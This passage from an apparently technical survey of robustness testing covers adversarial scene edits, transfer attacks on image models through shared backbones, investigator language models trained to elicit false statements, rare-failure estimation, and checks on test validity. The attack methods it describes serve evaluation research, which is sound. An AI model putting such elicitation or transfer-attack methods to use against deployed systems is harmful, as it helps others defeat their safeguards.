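| TbD | 99.1% | 94.0% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 100% → 69% |
| MDETR | 99.7% | 93.7% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 100% → 60% |

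The researchers' own state-input transformer receives a list of the objects instead of a picture. It still lost accuracy, so rendering the scene as an image can't explain all the failures. Questions about how many objects there are, or whether a particular object exists, were especially vulnerable.

The same models are more accurate after the search when the batches are larger. An adversary with 1,000 scenes has to learn moves that work on all of them, which is harder than specializing in ten. The difference between the 1.2 points MDETR lost in large batches and the 6.0 points it lost in small ones therefore reflects the difficulty of the search.

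The adversary's own input mattered even more. The results above come from an adversary that received a list of the objects and their positions. A second version worked from the pictures instead, and in batches of ten it did not lower the accuracy of TbD or MDETR. A tester with only this weaker adversary might have concluded that both models were fully robust.

In a small human study, participants compared pictures from before and after the moves and said whether the answer to the question had changed. They correctly said it had not in 91% of the cases that had fooled a model. People's usual accuracy on CLEVR is about 93%, so the new scenes were apparently not much harder for them.

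Mouselinos and colleagues also gave a random generator up to 5,000 tries to rearrange each picture. They report a relative drop in accuracy of at most 0.7% and conclude that random moves rarely fool the models. This is hard to reconcile with the models' ordinary error rates. SAN gets 28% of CLEVR questions wrong, and a random valid rearrangement is much like an ordinary new scene. If even one arrangement in 1,000 fooled a model, 5,000 tries would find one 99% of the time. The reported figures may be for the average random arrangement rather than the worst of 5,000. If so, keeping the worst one might have worked about as well as the trained adversary for several of the models.

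### Image models built from shared parts

A tester who can't inspect the target model can run the search on a surrogate, a similar model that is open to inspection, and then try the resulting inputs on the target. Surrogates are easy to make for image models because many developers download a backbone, a large network already trained to turn pictures into useful lists of numbers, and add a few layers of their own.

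Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much a tester gains from knowing the backbone. They adapted each of 21 public backbones to four datasets (two of everyday objects, one of flowers, and one of cats and dogs), adding either one or three new layers and training either all the weights or only the new layers. This gives 16 models per backbone, or 336 in total, although the paper reports 352.

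Each model served as the target, with the other models from the same backbone as surrogates. The sixteen models from each backbone form 240 ordered pairs, which makes about 5,000 pairs over all the backbones. The paper's total of about 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and targets probably includes several types of attack on each pair.

The attacks change every pixel in whichever direction most increases the model's error, by an amount too small for a person to notice. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels as a race car with more than 99% confidence after such changes.

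The study uses two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of altered images that fool the model used to create them. The transfer success rate (TSR) is the share that fool the target when the tester created them with a surrogate. Let *T* be the target, *S* the surrogate, *y* the correct label of image *x*, and *x*′ with a subscript the image altered with the help of that model. For a test set *D*,

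$$\mathrm{ASR}(T)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf 1\big[T(x'_T)\neq y\big]\qquad \mathrm{TSR}(S\to T)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf 1\big[T(x'_S)\neq y\big]$$

Both formulas use the same target and scoring, and differ only in what the tester knows. The gap ASR(*T*) − TSR(*S* → *T*) therefore measures how much the missing knowledge lowers the success rate. If direct attacks fool a target on 95% of images, and attacks through a surrogate with a different number of added layers fool it on 90%, then not knowing the number of layers lowers the tester's success rate by 5 percentage points.

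Not knowing whether the developer had adjusted all the weights or only the new layers reduced the attack's success the most. Not knowing the dataset had the second-largest effect, and not knowing the number of new layers had the smallest. If the developer had trained only the new layers, attacks through a surrogate worked nearly as well as direct ones, presumably because both models contained an identical backbone. Adjusting all the weights made the target much harder to fool through a surrogate.

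The researchers also tried an attack that uses the backbone alone. It alters the image until the backbone's list of numbers for it no longer resembles the original list, and it needs no information about the target's labels or added layers. In tests on one backbone, this attack was on average at least as effective as attacks through surrogates that had the same training recipe as the target but different final weights.

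Both rates include images that the target had misclassified before the attack. Subtracting one rate from the other removes most of this problem, but a transfer rate on its own can mislead. The highest transfer rates, about 89% on a dataset with 10 classes and 98% to 99% on one with 100 classes, came from backbones trained to add color to gray photographs. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time on the first dataset and 99% on the second. The attack may have reduced these models to guessing, or they may already have been poor classifiers.

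The paper also ranks the backbone attack above a strong black-box attack, and Arakelyan repeats this in the thesis. The black-box attack was a random search limited to 10 queries to the target per image, although the paper cites budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 queries for such methods. The ranking therefore shows only that the backbone attack beats a black-box search stopped very early. The comparisons between surrogates and direct attacks do not depend on the query limit.

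### People as searchers

People can also search for a model's weaknesses, which is how ANLI, the difficult dataset on which paraphrases changed so many labels, was built. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a passage and a label such as "contradiction", and asked them to write a hypothesis that deserved this label but that a model would label differently. After each try, the workers saw the model's probabilities and could try again. Other workers checked the apparent successes, and the researchers trained the next round's model on the examples collected so far.

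| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | Several copies of RoBERTa | Several copies of RoBERTa |
| Tries allowed per passage and label | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Hypotheses that the model appeared to get wrong | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Errors that other workers confirmed, as a share of all hypotheses | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per confirmed error | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

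Giving workers more tries can hide the improvement between rounds. If each try had an independent 29.7% chance of success, a worker with five tries would fool the first model 83% of the time. With a 16.6% chance per try, a worker with ten tries would fool the second model 84% of the time. An any-of-k rate would show no progress, although the second model made apparent errors only a little more than half as often as the first. The third round also included new kinds of text, such as news and fiction. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed error rate continued to fall, to 6.9%.

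The share of apparent errors that the other workers failed to confirm also rose as the models improved, from 38% in round 1 to about 51% in round 2. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so the searchers' own mistakes account for a larger share of their disagreements with it.

People writing adversarial examples also tend to repeat what works. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) suggests that BERT handled numbers badly, so people wrote many examples about numbers in round 1. The test set therefore reflects one model's weaknesses, and using it to compare that model with others is unfair.

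Later projects varied the method. In *Beat the AI* (2020), people wrote reading-comprehension questions against three progressively stronger models. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), a language model suggested questions and answers that people could edit. That study reports both the confirmed error rate and the time workers spent, which shows how much effort each failure took.

### Language models as searchers

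Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, automated the search by training a language model, the investigator, to write prompts that make another model behave in a chosen way. The target behavior might be a false explanation, such as that veins look blue because the blood in them lacks oxygen. The training has four stages:

1. Give the target model ordinary prompts and record its responses.
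2. Train the investigator on these pairs in reverse, so that it predicts a prompt from a response.
3. Have the investigator propose several prompts for each desired response, and reinforce those that make the response more likely.
4. Repeat stage 3 with a penalty for prompts like those it has already found.

Without the last stage, the investigator often settled on prompts that began "Repeat after me". These work on almost any model, so they reveal little about a particular model's weaknesses. Most experiments targeted Llama 3.1 8B. The finished investigators elicited hallucinations at a rate of 85%. This rate measures how well they could obtain false statements on purpose, and ordinary users would receive them much less often.

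The outcome of an automated search also varies from run to run. *AuditBench* (2026) uses an investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 to find hidden behaviors in other models, and runs the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. If an investigator has a 25% chance of finding a behavior in one run, the chance that 16 independent runs all miss it is about 1%.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

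Any search that checks its inputs properly gives a lower limit on the share of items that can be altered to make the model fail. More tries or a better search method can raise this figure but can't lower it. Kohli and colleagues report that many image models that seemed robust against weak attacks got almost nothing right against stronger ones.

A published failure rate should therefore come with a description of the search. The most useful details are the number of queries per item, what the searcher could see, and how many times it restarted. It also helps to give the failure rate after different amounts of searching. If the rate is still rising when the search stops, a longer search would probably find a much higher one. A rate that has levelled off is only limited evidence that few faults remain, because the searcher may have run out of ideas.

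Random testing provides a real upper limit, though an expensive one. If a model passes *n* independent random tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate *p* is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a model fails less than once in 100,000 inputs takes about 300,000 randomly drawn tests without a failure. This calculation doesn't apply to a search, because its inputs are not random draws from a defined population. A poor search method can try 300,000 minor variations of one harmless input.

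Formal verification avoids the problem by calculating limits on a model's output that hold for every input in a given range, such as every small change to one image. Kohli and colleagues point out that no amount of testing can guarantee this. But in 2019 these calculations did not scale easily to modern networks, and some could fail to prove a property that was true.

### Estimating how often rare failures happen

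A tester can search for failures and still estimate their frequency by correcting for the way the search chose its inputs. This technique is called importance sampling. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in the population of interest, *Q*(*x*) its probability in the tester's sample, and *F*(*x*) 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

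Suppose a model fails on 10% of problems containing the fraction 2/7 and on no others, and that 1% of all problems contain it. The true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random problems would produce about one failure. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 problems contain 2/7, about 50 will fail. Such problems are 50 times as common in this sample as in the population, so the tester weights each failure by 1/50. The estimate is still 0.1%, but its standard error is about 0.014 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for random sampling.

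In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on arithmetic templates like those of GSM-Symbolic, with about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In one answer, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had trouble with 35 × 43 in another template. These errors are systematic because a single number predicts most of them.

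The researchers first test random versions of a template and note which names and numbers appear in the failures. They then sample those values more often and repeat the process ten times. The final sample always includes some purely random versions, in case the search has missed a kind of failure. On one template, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An ordinary test would be too small to detect these differences.

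The method needed up to 156 times fewer samples than random testing for equal precision. The largest reduction was for Gemini on one template, with the most common of 16 answers taken as the final answer. With 8 answers, the reduction on the same template was less than threefold, and on some other templates there was almost none. The method helps most when failures are concentrated on a few values. Taking the most common answer removes random slips and leaves errors that the model makes nearly every time, which are concentrated on fewer values.

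Importance sampling can also give a falsely low estimate. Uesato and colleagues note that finding a failure requires only one example, whereas estimating the failure rate requires sampling every kind of failure. If the search almost never tries the inputs behind half of the failures, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, and the error won't be detectable from the sample. Parulekar and Liu warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that existing estimators can be systematically biased or wrongly return zero.

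If failures come in degrees, a tester can approach the rare ones in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied prompts that make models write extremely long or repetitive responses. A simplified version starts with 100 random prompts and keeps the ten with the longest responses. It then creates 100 new prompts by varying these ten, accepting only prompts whose responses are at least as long as the shortest of the ten, and repeats. If *m* is the number of stages, *p*₀ the share kept at each stage, and *n*_F the number of the final *N* prompts that reach the target length, the estimated probability is

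$$\hat p=p_0^{\,m-1}\,\frac{n_F}{N}$$

With three stages, *p*₀ = 0.1 and 30 of the last 100 prompts reaching the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 responses for some estimates. But the prompts were strings of words picked by a formula from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which model supplied the vocabulary. They therefore describe the probabilities as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of what happens in ordinary use.

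Other methods target rare failures that a model's random choice of words can produce even when the prompt stays the same. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from importance sampling with 1,000 responses per prompt usually matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its responses and use more of the budget to continue those that seem likely to end in the failure.

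A tester who has seen no failures at all can try to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test prompt the probability *p* that it produces a given behavior, even if this is far below 1%. They convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log\Pr(\text{score}>\psi)=a\psi+b$$

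Setting the left side to log(1/*n*) and solving for *ψ* gives the score that about one prompt in *n* should exceed. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behavior, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. In base 10, −log *p* falls from 3 to 2, so the factor is two thirds. Applying that factor again gives 1.33 for one prompt in 10,000, or a 4.6% chance, and then 0.89 for one in 100,000, or a 13% chance.

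The researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. For harmful requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings they tried for these requests, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. The forecasting line depends on ten prompts, so a different sample can change the forecast considerably. The largest test covered three orders of magnitude, while a popular model receives billions of requests.

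Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. This is reasonable when people use a model much as earlier users did, but not when a user studies each refusal or mistake and adjusts the next prompt. A forecast based on randomly drawn prompts can badly underestimate how soon such a search will succeed.

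## Checking that the test inputs are valid and fair

A search that keeps every input a model fails on will also keep faulty inputs, because a sensible answer will not match a wrong answer key. An altered input is valid if the expected relation holds for it. For example, a paraphrase must mean the same as the original, and a puzzle must have a solution. If an input is invalid, the tester can wrongly count the model's answer as a mistake. Valid inputs can still make a test unfair if they are harder than the originals, or if the tester chose them because one model gets them wrong.

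### How a few bad inputs inflate an error rate

Annotators in the NLI rewording study by Arakelyan and colleagues accepted 99 of 100 sampled paraphrases. The study reported an any-of-five rate, so a single invalid paraphrase can affect an item's result. If 1% of paraphrases are invalid and are distributed at random, the chance that an item has at least one among its five is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Invalid paraphrases could therefore add up to 4.9 percentage points to the rate if they always change the label.

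More generally, let *v* be the invalid share, *k* the number of paraphrases per item and *r* the rate that valid paraphrases alone would produce. In this worst case,

$$r_{\text{observed}}=1-(1-r)(1-v)^k$$

The observed rate on MNLI was 12.9%. With *v* at 1%, the true rate would be 8.4%.

However, the 1% estimate of *v* comes from a sample of only 100, and its 95% upper limit is about 5.4%. That many invalid paraphrases could produce a rate of 24% on their own, and 2.7% would be enough to explain the entire 12.9%. This worst case is unlikely because the tested model screened the paraphrases itself. An invalid paraphrase entered the test only if the model had missed the change in meaning, in which case it had less reason to change its label.

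The paper's figure for agreement between the annotators raises another doubt. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The paper reports a kappa of 0.94. Kappa would be 1 if both annotators had rejected the same single pair out of 100, and 0 if only one of them had rejected it. With one disagreement, kappa would be 0.94 only if each annotator had rejected about nine pairs. The 99% and the 0.94 therefore can't both describe the same 100 yes-or-no judgments, and one of them may be a mistake.

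Reviewing more pairs would narrow the uncertainty. If reviewers found no faults in 600 randomly chosen pairs, the upper limit on the invalid share would be about 0.5%, which could add at most 2.5 points to an any-of-five rate. Reviewing the failures often takes less work. If reviewers examine 100 items that failed and find that a valid paraphrase changed the label in 92 of them, the corrected rate is 0.92 × 12.9%, or 11.9%. The reviewers should also see some items that passed, without knowing which are which, so that they don't look harder for faults in the failures.

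### What each kind of check can catch

| Check | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment check | An NLI model finds that the two sentences entail each other | Faults in that model's own judgment |
| Reversible edit | A program can recover the original exactly, so the edit loses no information | Whether the altered text is much harder to read |
| Language-model judge | Another model finds that the meaning, or the correct answer, is unchanged | The judge's own mistakes, and valid inputs that it wrongly rejects |
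| Human review | People who understand the task agree with the expected relation | Rare faults, because people can review only a small sample |

Whether test inputs need filtering depends on how the tester makes them. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) surveys paraphrasing methods and reports that at least 17.7% of the sentences produced by an earlier method were not paraphrases and at least 14.0% were ungrammatical.

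An imperfect judge improves such a collection but does not clean it completely. Suppose 18% of the paraphrases are invalid, and the judge accepts 95% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones. The invalid share among the accepted paraphrases is

$$\frac{0.18\times0.20}{0.18\times0.20+0.82\times0.95}\approx4.4\%$$

In the worst case, this is still enough to add 20 points to an any-of-five rate.

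A judge can also make a model look better than it is by rejecting valid inputs that the model would have answered incorrectly, as GPT-5.5 may have done when it screened the irrelevant clauses. Testers should therefore have people review a sample of the rejected inputs as well as the accepted ones.

### Weighting an attack by its correct inputs

Thorne and colleagues proposed a score that takes the remaining faults into account. They tested six programs that decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, using several methods of altering the claims. For method *a*, let *c*ₐ be the share of altered claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and suitable for the task. Let *S* be the set of programs, and *f*ₛ,ₐ the share of these claims for which program *s* gives the right label and, where needed, the right evidence. The potency of the method is

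$$\text{Potency}(a)=c_a\times\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\left(1-f_{s,a}\right)$$

The researchers estimated *c*ₐ by checking about 100 claims from each method.

| Method | Average failure rate | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| No alteration | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| Rules learned from one program's errors | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
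| Automatic synonyms and paraphrases | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

Automatic paraphrasing caused the most failures, but it had the lowest potency because two thirds of the claims it produced were faulty. The hand-written rules, such as turning "X was directed by Y" into "Y is the director of X", caused nearly as many failures with far fewer faulty claims.

Multiplying by *c*ₐ is accurate only if the programs fail equally often on correct and faulty claims, but a wrong label makes an apparent failure more likely. With automatic paraphrasing, 66% of the claims were faulty and 65.64% of the answers were failures, so every failure could have come from a faulty claim. With the hand-written rules, only 10.5% of the claims were faulty, so if the sample was representative, at least 52.7% of all the answers were failures on correct claims. A tester can avoid this problem by calculating the failure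 rate only on claims that people have confirmed.

Potency also includes errors that the programs would have made anyway. Unaltered claims scored 43.46%, so the hand-written rules added about 13 points.

### Separating vulnerability from difficulty

A model may do worse on a set of valid adversarial inputs simply because they are harder on average. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, separate the two effects by sorting items into levels of difficulty. If *p*(*h*) is the share of items at level *h* and *A*(*h*) the model's accuracy at that level, then

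$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_h p(h)\,A(h)$$

Suppose a model answers 95% of easy items and 50% of hard items correctly. On an original test with 80% easy items, it scores 86%. On an adversarial test with 40% easy items, it should score 68% even if it has no special weakness. If it scores 60%, then 18 points of the 26-point drop come from the larger share of hard items, and the other 8 need another explanation.

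In the paper's main example, an image classifier scored 77% on an ordinary test and 69% on a version with more difficult pictures. The training data had also changed, so the 8-point gap reflected several effects. Training on more hard pictures improved accuracy on hard pictures but sometimes reduced it on easy ones. Comparing accuracy at each difficulty level shows these changes, which the two averages don't show.

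Mehrbakhsh and colleagues measure an item's difficulty by how often a range of other models get it wrong. These models should predate the adversarial test so that it has not influenced them. If the tester draws the hard items at random from original items of the same difficulty, they can reweight the accuracy at each difficulty level to recover the score on the original test. This does not work if the tester wrote the hard items to exploit a particular weakness, because such items do not represent ordinary items of the same difficulty.

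Measuring difficulty this way can also hide a shortcut that many models share. A difficulty score based on the four models in the original HANS study would rate sentences on which word matching fails as hard. The correction would then attribute the models' errors to difficulty instead of to the shortcut that HANS was built to detect. For shared shortcuts, human accuracy is a better measure of difficulty, provided that people find the task manageable.

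### The river-crossing puzzles that had no solution

A 2025 dispute showed how an impossible item can enter a test in which a computer scores every answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, and the Apple researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

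In one puzzle, *N* actors and their *N* agents must cross a river in a boat that holds *k* people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. The test used a boat for two with up to three pairs, and a boat for three with four or more. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three. The test included such puzzles and scored the models as failing them.

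Shojaee and colleagues responded by removing the puzzles with six or more pairs. They argued that their conclusion still held because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move around move 4. The impossible puzzles therefore did not cause the failures on smaller puzzles, although they made the models appear to fail across a wider range of sizes.

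Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on solvable puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, running each puzzle ten times. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, so not all reasoning models of the time shared the early failures. It also reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which can carry at most five pairs across.

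The success with 100 pairs is not very impressive, because a boat for four allows a simple, repetitive solution. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over, until everyone is across after 197 moves. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no rule is broken. Shojaee and colleagues reasonably objected that a larger boat changes the puzzle. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the tester also considers the size of the boat.

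Dellibarda Varela and colleagues make a related slip in explaining their results. They suggest that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three are easier because they have more solutions, but by the rule in their own paper, these puzzles have no solutions.

The dispute also covered the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the test's limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. Even 12 may be too many, because the prompt required a complete list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer, which would also take about 82,000 tokens.

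The output limit can't explain why models began failing at seven or eight disks, since eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen argues that models sometimes cut long answers short even when they have room, and reports that several models wrote a correct program for 15 disks in a small number of trials. Writing a program shows that a model can state the method, but not that it can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, it still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the only problem.

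Newer models do better on river crossing. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, both since superseded, stayed reliable on river crossing as the puzzles grew, while the other four often failed from the second level onwards. If any model solves a puzzle correctly, the puzzle is solvable, so the other models can't have failed it because it was impossible.

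If no model solves a puzzle, the tester needs a proof or an exhaustive search to determine whether it can be solved. Some puzzles have a simple rule for this. For measuring water with two jugs, Utsho and colleagues give the rule that the target must be no larger than the bigger jug and divisible by the greatest common divisor of the two capacities. With jugs of 6 and 9 litres, every measurable amount is a multiple of 3, so measuring 4 litres is impossible.

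The scoring program needs checking too. In another of their puzzles, a checker may jump only over a piece of the opposite color, but the published scoring procedure tests only whether the square in between is occupied. A solution in which a checker jumps over a piece of its own color could therefore pass. Running a few deliberately illegal solutions through the program would have revealed this.

A test's instructions should also match its scoring. Lawsen notes that one of Apple's puzzles asked for the shortest sequence of moves, although the scoring accepted any legal sequence. Finding the shortest solution to that puzzle can be far harder than finding any solution, so the prompt may have posed a harder task than the one being scored.

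### Items chosen because one model fails them

Suppose models A and B both answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A tester who keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong will find that A scores 0% and B about 80%, although the two are equally accurate. If A's answers vary from run to run, A will score a few points on a second run, but the comparison will still be unfair.

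Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of a subtler kind of selection. They used each of 18 language models in turn to filter four datasets. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of random parts of the training data, removed the test items that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process.

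Filtering with a stronger model left items that were harder for every model. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, which is not far above guessing. Scores fell most for models built on the same pretrained network as the filter. The ranking of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering, partly because scores this close can change order by chance.

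The filter also kept too many items on which human annotators had disagreed. Some disagreements reflect real ambiguity, but others come from mistakes in the answer key. These mistakes make up a larger share of a better model's apparent failures, as crowdworkers' mistakes did in ANLI. If 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions have the wrong official answer, a model that is really right 90% of the time will appear to fail about 98 of the good questions and 18 of the bad ones, so bad questions make up about 16% of its apparent failures. A model that is really right 98% of the time will appear to fail about 20 good questions and 20 bad ones, so bad questions make up about half.

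One remedy is to select items with a model that is neither being compared nor closely related to one that is. Another is to keep every item that at least one of the compared models fails. Each model then makes the same number of errors on the selected items as on the full test, so the ranking does not change. Phang and colleagues found that adversarial selection did produce harder tests, and they do not reject it, but the resulting scores are safer for finding weaknesses than for ranking models.

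### Inputs that look like a test

A language model may recognize an artificial input as a test and respond differently than it would in ordinary use. Scrambled text, a puzzle with numbered pairs of actors and agents, and a stray remark about a professor's opinion would be unusual in a real request. Recognizing the test could lower the error rate if the model checks its work more carefully or looks out for tricks, or raise it if, for instance, the model assumes that every number in a puzzle matters.

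If a model recognizes a share *g* of the inputs as tests, and fails at rate *r*₁ on those and *r*₀ on the rest, the measured rate is

$$r=g\,r_1+(1-g)\,r_0$$

If a model recognizes 60% of the test inputs as tests (*g*), and fails on 5% of those (*r*₁) and 20% of the rest (*r*₀), the measured failure rate is 11%, but the rate in ordinary use could be 20%. A tester can check for this difference by building the same alteration into realistic requests, preferably based on real ones, and comparing the failure rates. The two sets should be equally difficult, or the comparison will measure difficulty instead. Searching the chain of thought for remarks about being tested can also help, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

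### An order for the checks

1. Before running any model, write down the expected relation and how the scoring will treat refusals and replies that a problem has no solution.
2. Confirm that every item has the stated answer or at least one solution, and that a full answer fits within the output limit.
3. Run known correct and incorrect answers through the scoring program.
4. Filter the altered inputs with a program, or with a model other than the one being tested.
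5. Have people review a random sample of accepted inputs, some rejected ones and a sample of the failures, without telling them the results. Report the invalid share with its confidence interval.
6. Compare the difficulty of the original and altered inputs, using human accuracy where models may share a shortcut.
7. Before ranking models, make sure that none of them, and no close relative, influenced the choice of items more than the others did.
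8. Repeat part of the test with inputs that resemble ordinary use.

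## Telling a systematic reasoning error from other causes of failure

A wrong answer to a valid input shows that the model made a mistake, but not what kind. In the altered problem about Natalia's clips, she sells 30 in April and a fifth as many in May, so the correct total is 36. Different faults would lead to different wrong answers.

| The model's answer | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
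| 35, from 30 + 5 | It misread "a fifth as many" as "five" | Have it restate the problem first |
| 46, from 30 + 6 | It made a slip in calculation | Give it a calculator |
| 72 | It remembered the answer to the original | Use a problem that nobody has published |
| None, or a guess | It had too little room to work | Raise the length limit |
| 45, from 30 + 15 | It follows a faulty rule, such as always taking half | Try other fractions in new problems |

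A single answer can only suggest a cause. A model might also output 45 because it memorized the words "half as many" from the original. The tester should rerun the same input to rule out chance, then apply the controls to a whole set of failures and see which control restores the correct answers.

### Ruling out the simpler causes

If a model restates a problem correctly and still gets it wrong, misreading can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues used a different control in their typo experiments, replacing the tokens of each misspelled word with the original tokens. Four open-weight models then regained their full accuracy on GSM8K. The researchers conclude that the typos had damaged the input and left the reasoning intact. But restoring every token recreates the original problem, so the models were bound to do as well as before. The result doesn't show whether the models failed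 to read the misspelled words or read them and then reasoned worse.

Their results for numbers are more informative. On GSM8K problems that the models had solved without typos, swapping neighboring characters in a tenth of the words led to a wrong answer 77% of the time if a typo fell in a number, and 33% of the time otherwise. Swapping two digits can turn 48 into 84, which changes the correct answer, so a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. Invalid items may therefore account for some of the accuracy that models, including GPT-5.4, lost to typos on this dataset.

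A tester can find a slip in calculation by checking each step as if the earlier ones were right. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, planted a wrong calculation in partial solutions to 100 GSM8K problems and had 13 models finish them. One planted error gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini then halved this and answered 27 instead of 28. Every step it wrote itself was correct, so the planted slip accounts for the wrong answer. If a model's own failures follow this pattern, a calculator should remove most of them, as it did for Phi-2 on the GSM-Symbolic problems.

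The same experiment shows that models differ in whether they check earlier work. Gemini 3 Flash labeled a similar planted error a typo and corrected it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was as accurate with the errors as without them, but the accuracy of the small model Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22%. A planted error can also lead to a wrong answer indirectly. In another condition, the partial solution to a problem about daily squats ended with a claim that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B never used this equation, but it reinterpreted the whole problem and answered 60 instead of 45.

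A memorized answer is easiest to recognize when the model gives the original's answer to an altered problem. Familiarity can also help in subtler ways, for example if the model has seen the solution method next to the same wording. To measure this, the tester can apply the same kind of alteration to published and unpublished problems. Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the accuracy on published problems before and after the alteration, and *U*₀ and *U*₁ the same for unpublished ones. Then

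$$\text{excess drop}=(P_0-P_1)-(U_0-U_1)$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on published problems and from 75% to 71% on unpublished ones, the drop is 16 points larger on the published problems. Harder arithmetic would lower accuracy on both sets, so it can't easily explain the difference if the sets are otherwise alike. Few collections allow this comparison, but the 180 problems for Štefánik and colleagues' competition could, because half of them had never appeared on the internet.

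A model with too little room to write out its reasoning may fail at problems it could otherwise solve. On GSM8K, Zhu and colleagues found that prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 42% to 90%, so most of its earlier failures were not evidence of a faulty rule. With typos, its accuracy fell to 70% even when it reasoned step by step, and lack of room is unlikely to explain that drop. Testers should also count answers that reach the length limit separately.

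### Predicting the next failure

If failures remain after these controls, a faulty rule becomes more likely, but ruling out other causes doesn't identify the rule. The tester also needs to group the failures, state which feature they share, and test that claim on new items.

*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a visual tool built around a workflow of this kind for image classifiers. A user might notice that many of the cats a model labels as dogs are sitting on grass. The tool then helps the user check whether the model associates grass with dogs and, separately, whether this association causes the errors. The association could exist without causing the errors, for instance if cats photographed outdoors are also smaller and blurrier.

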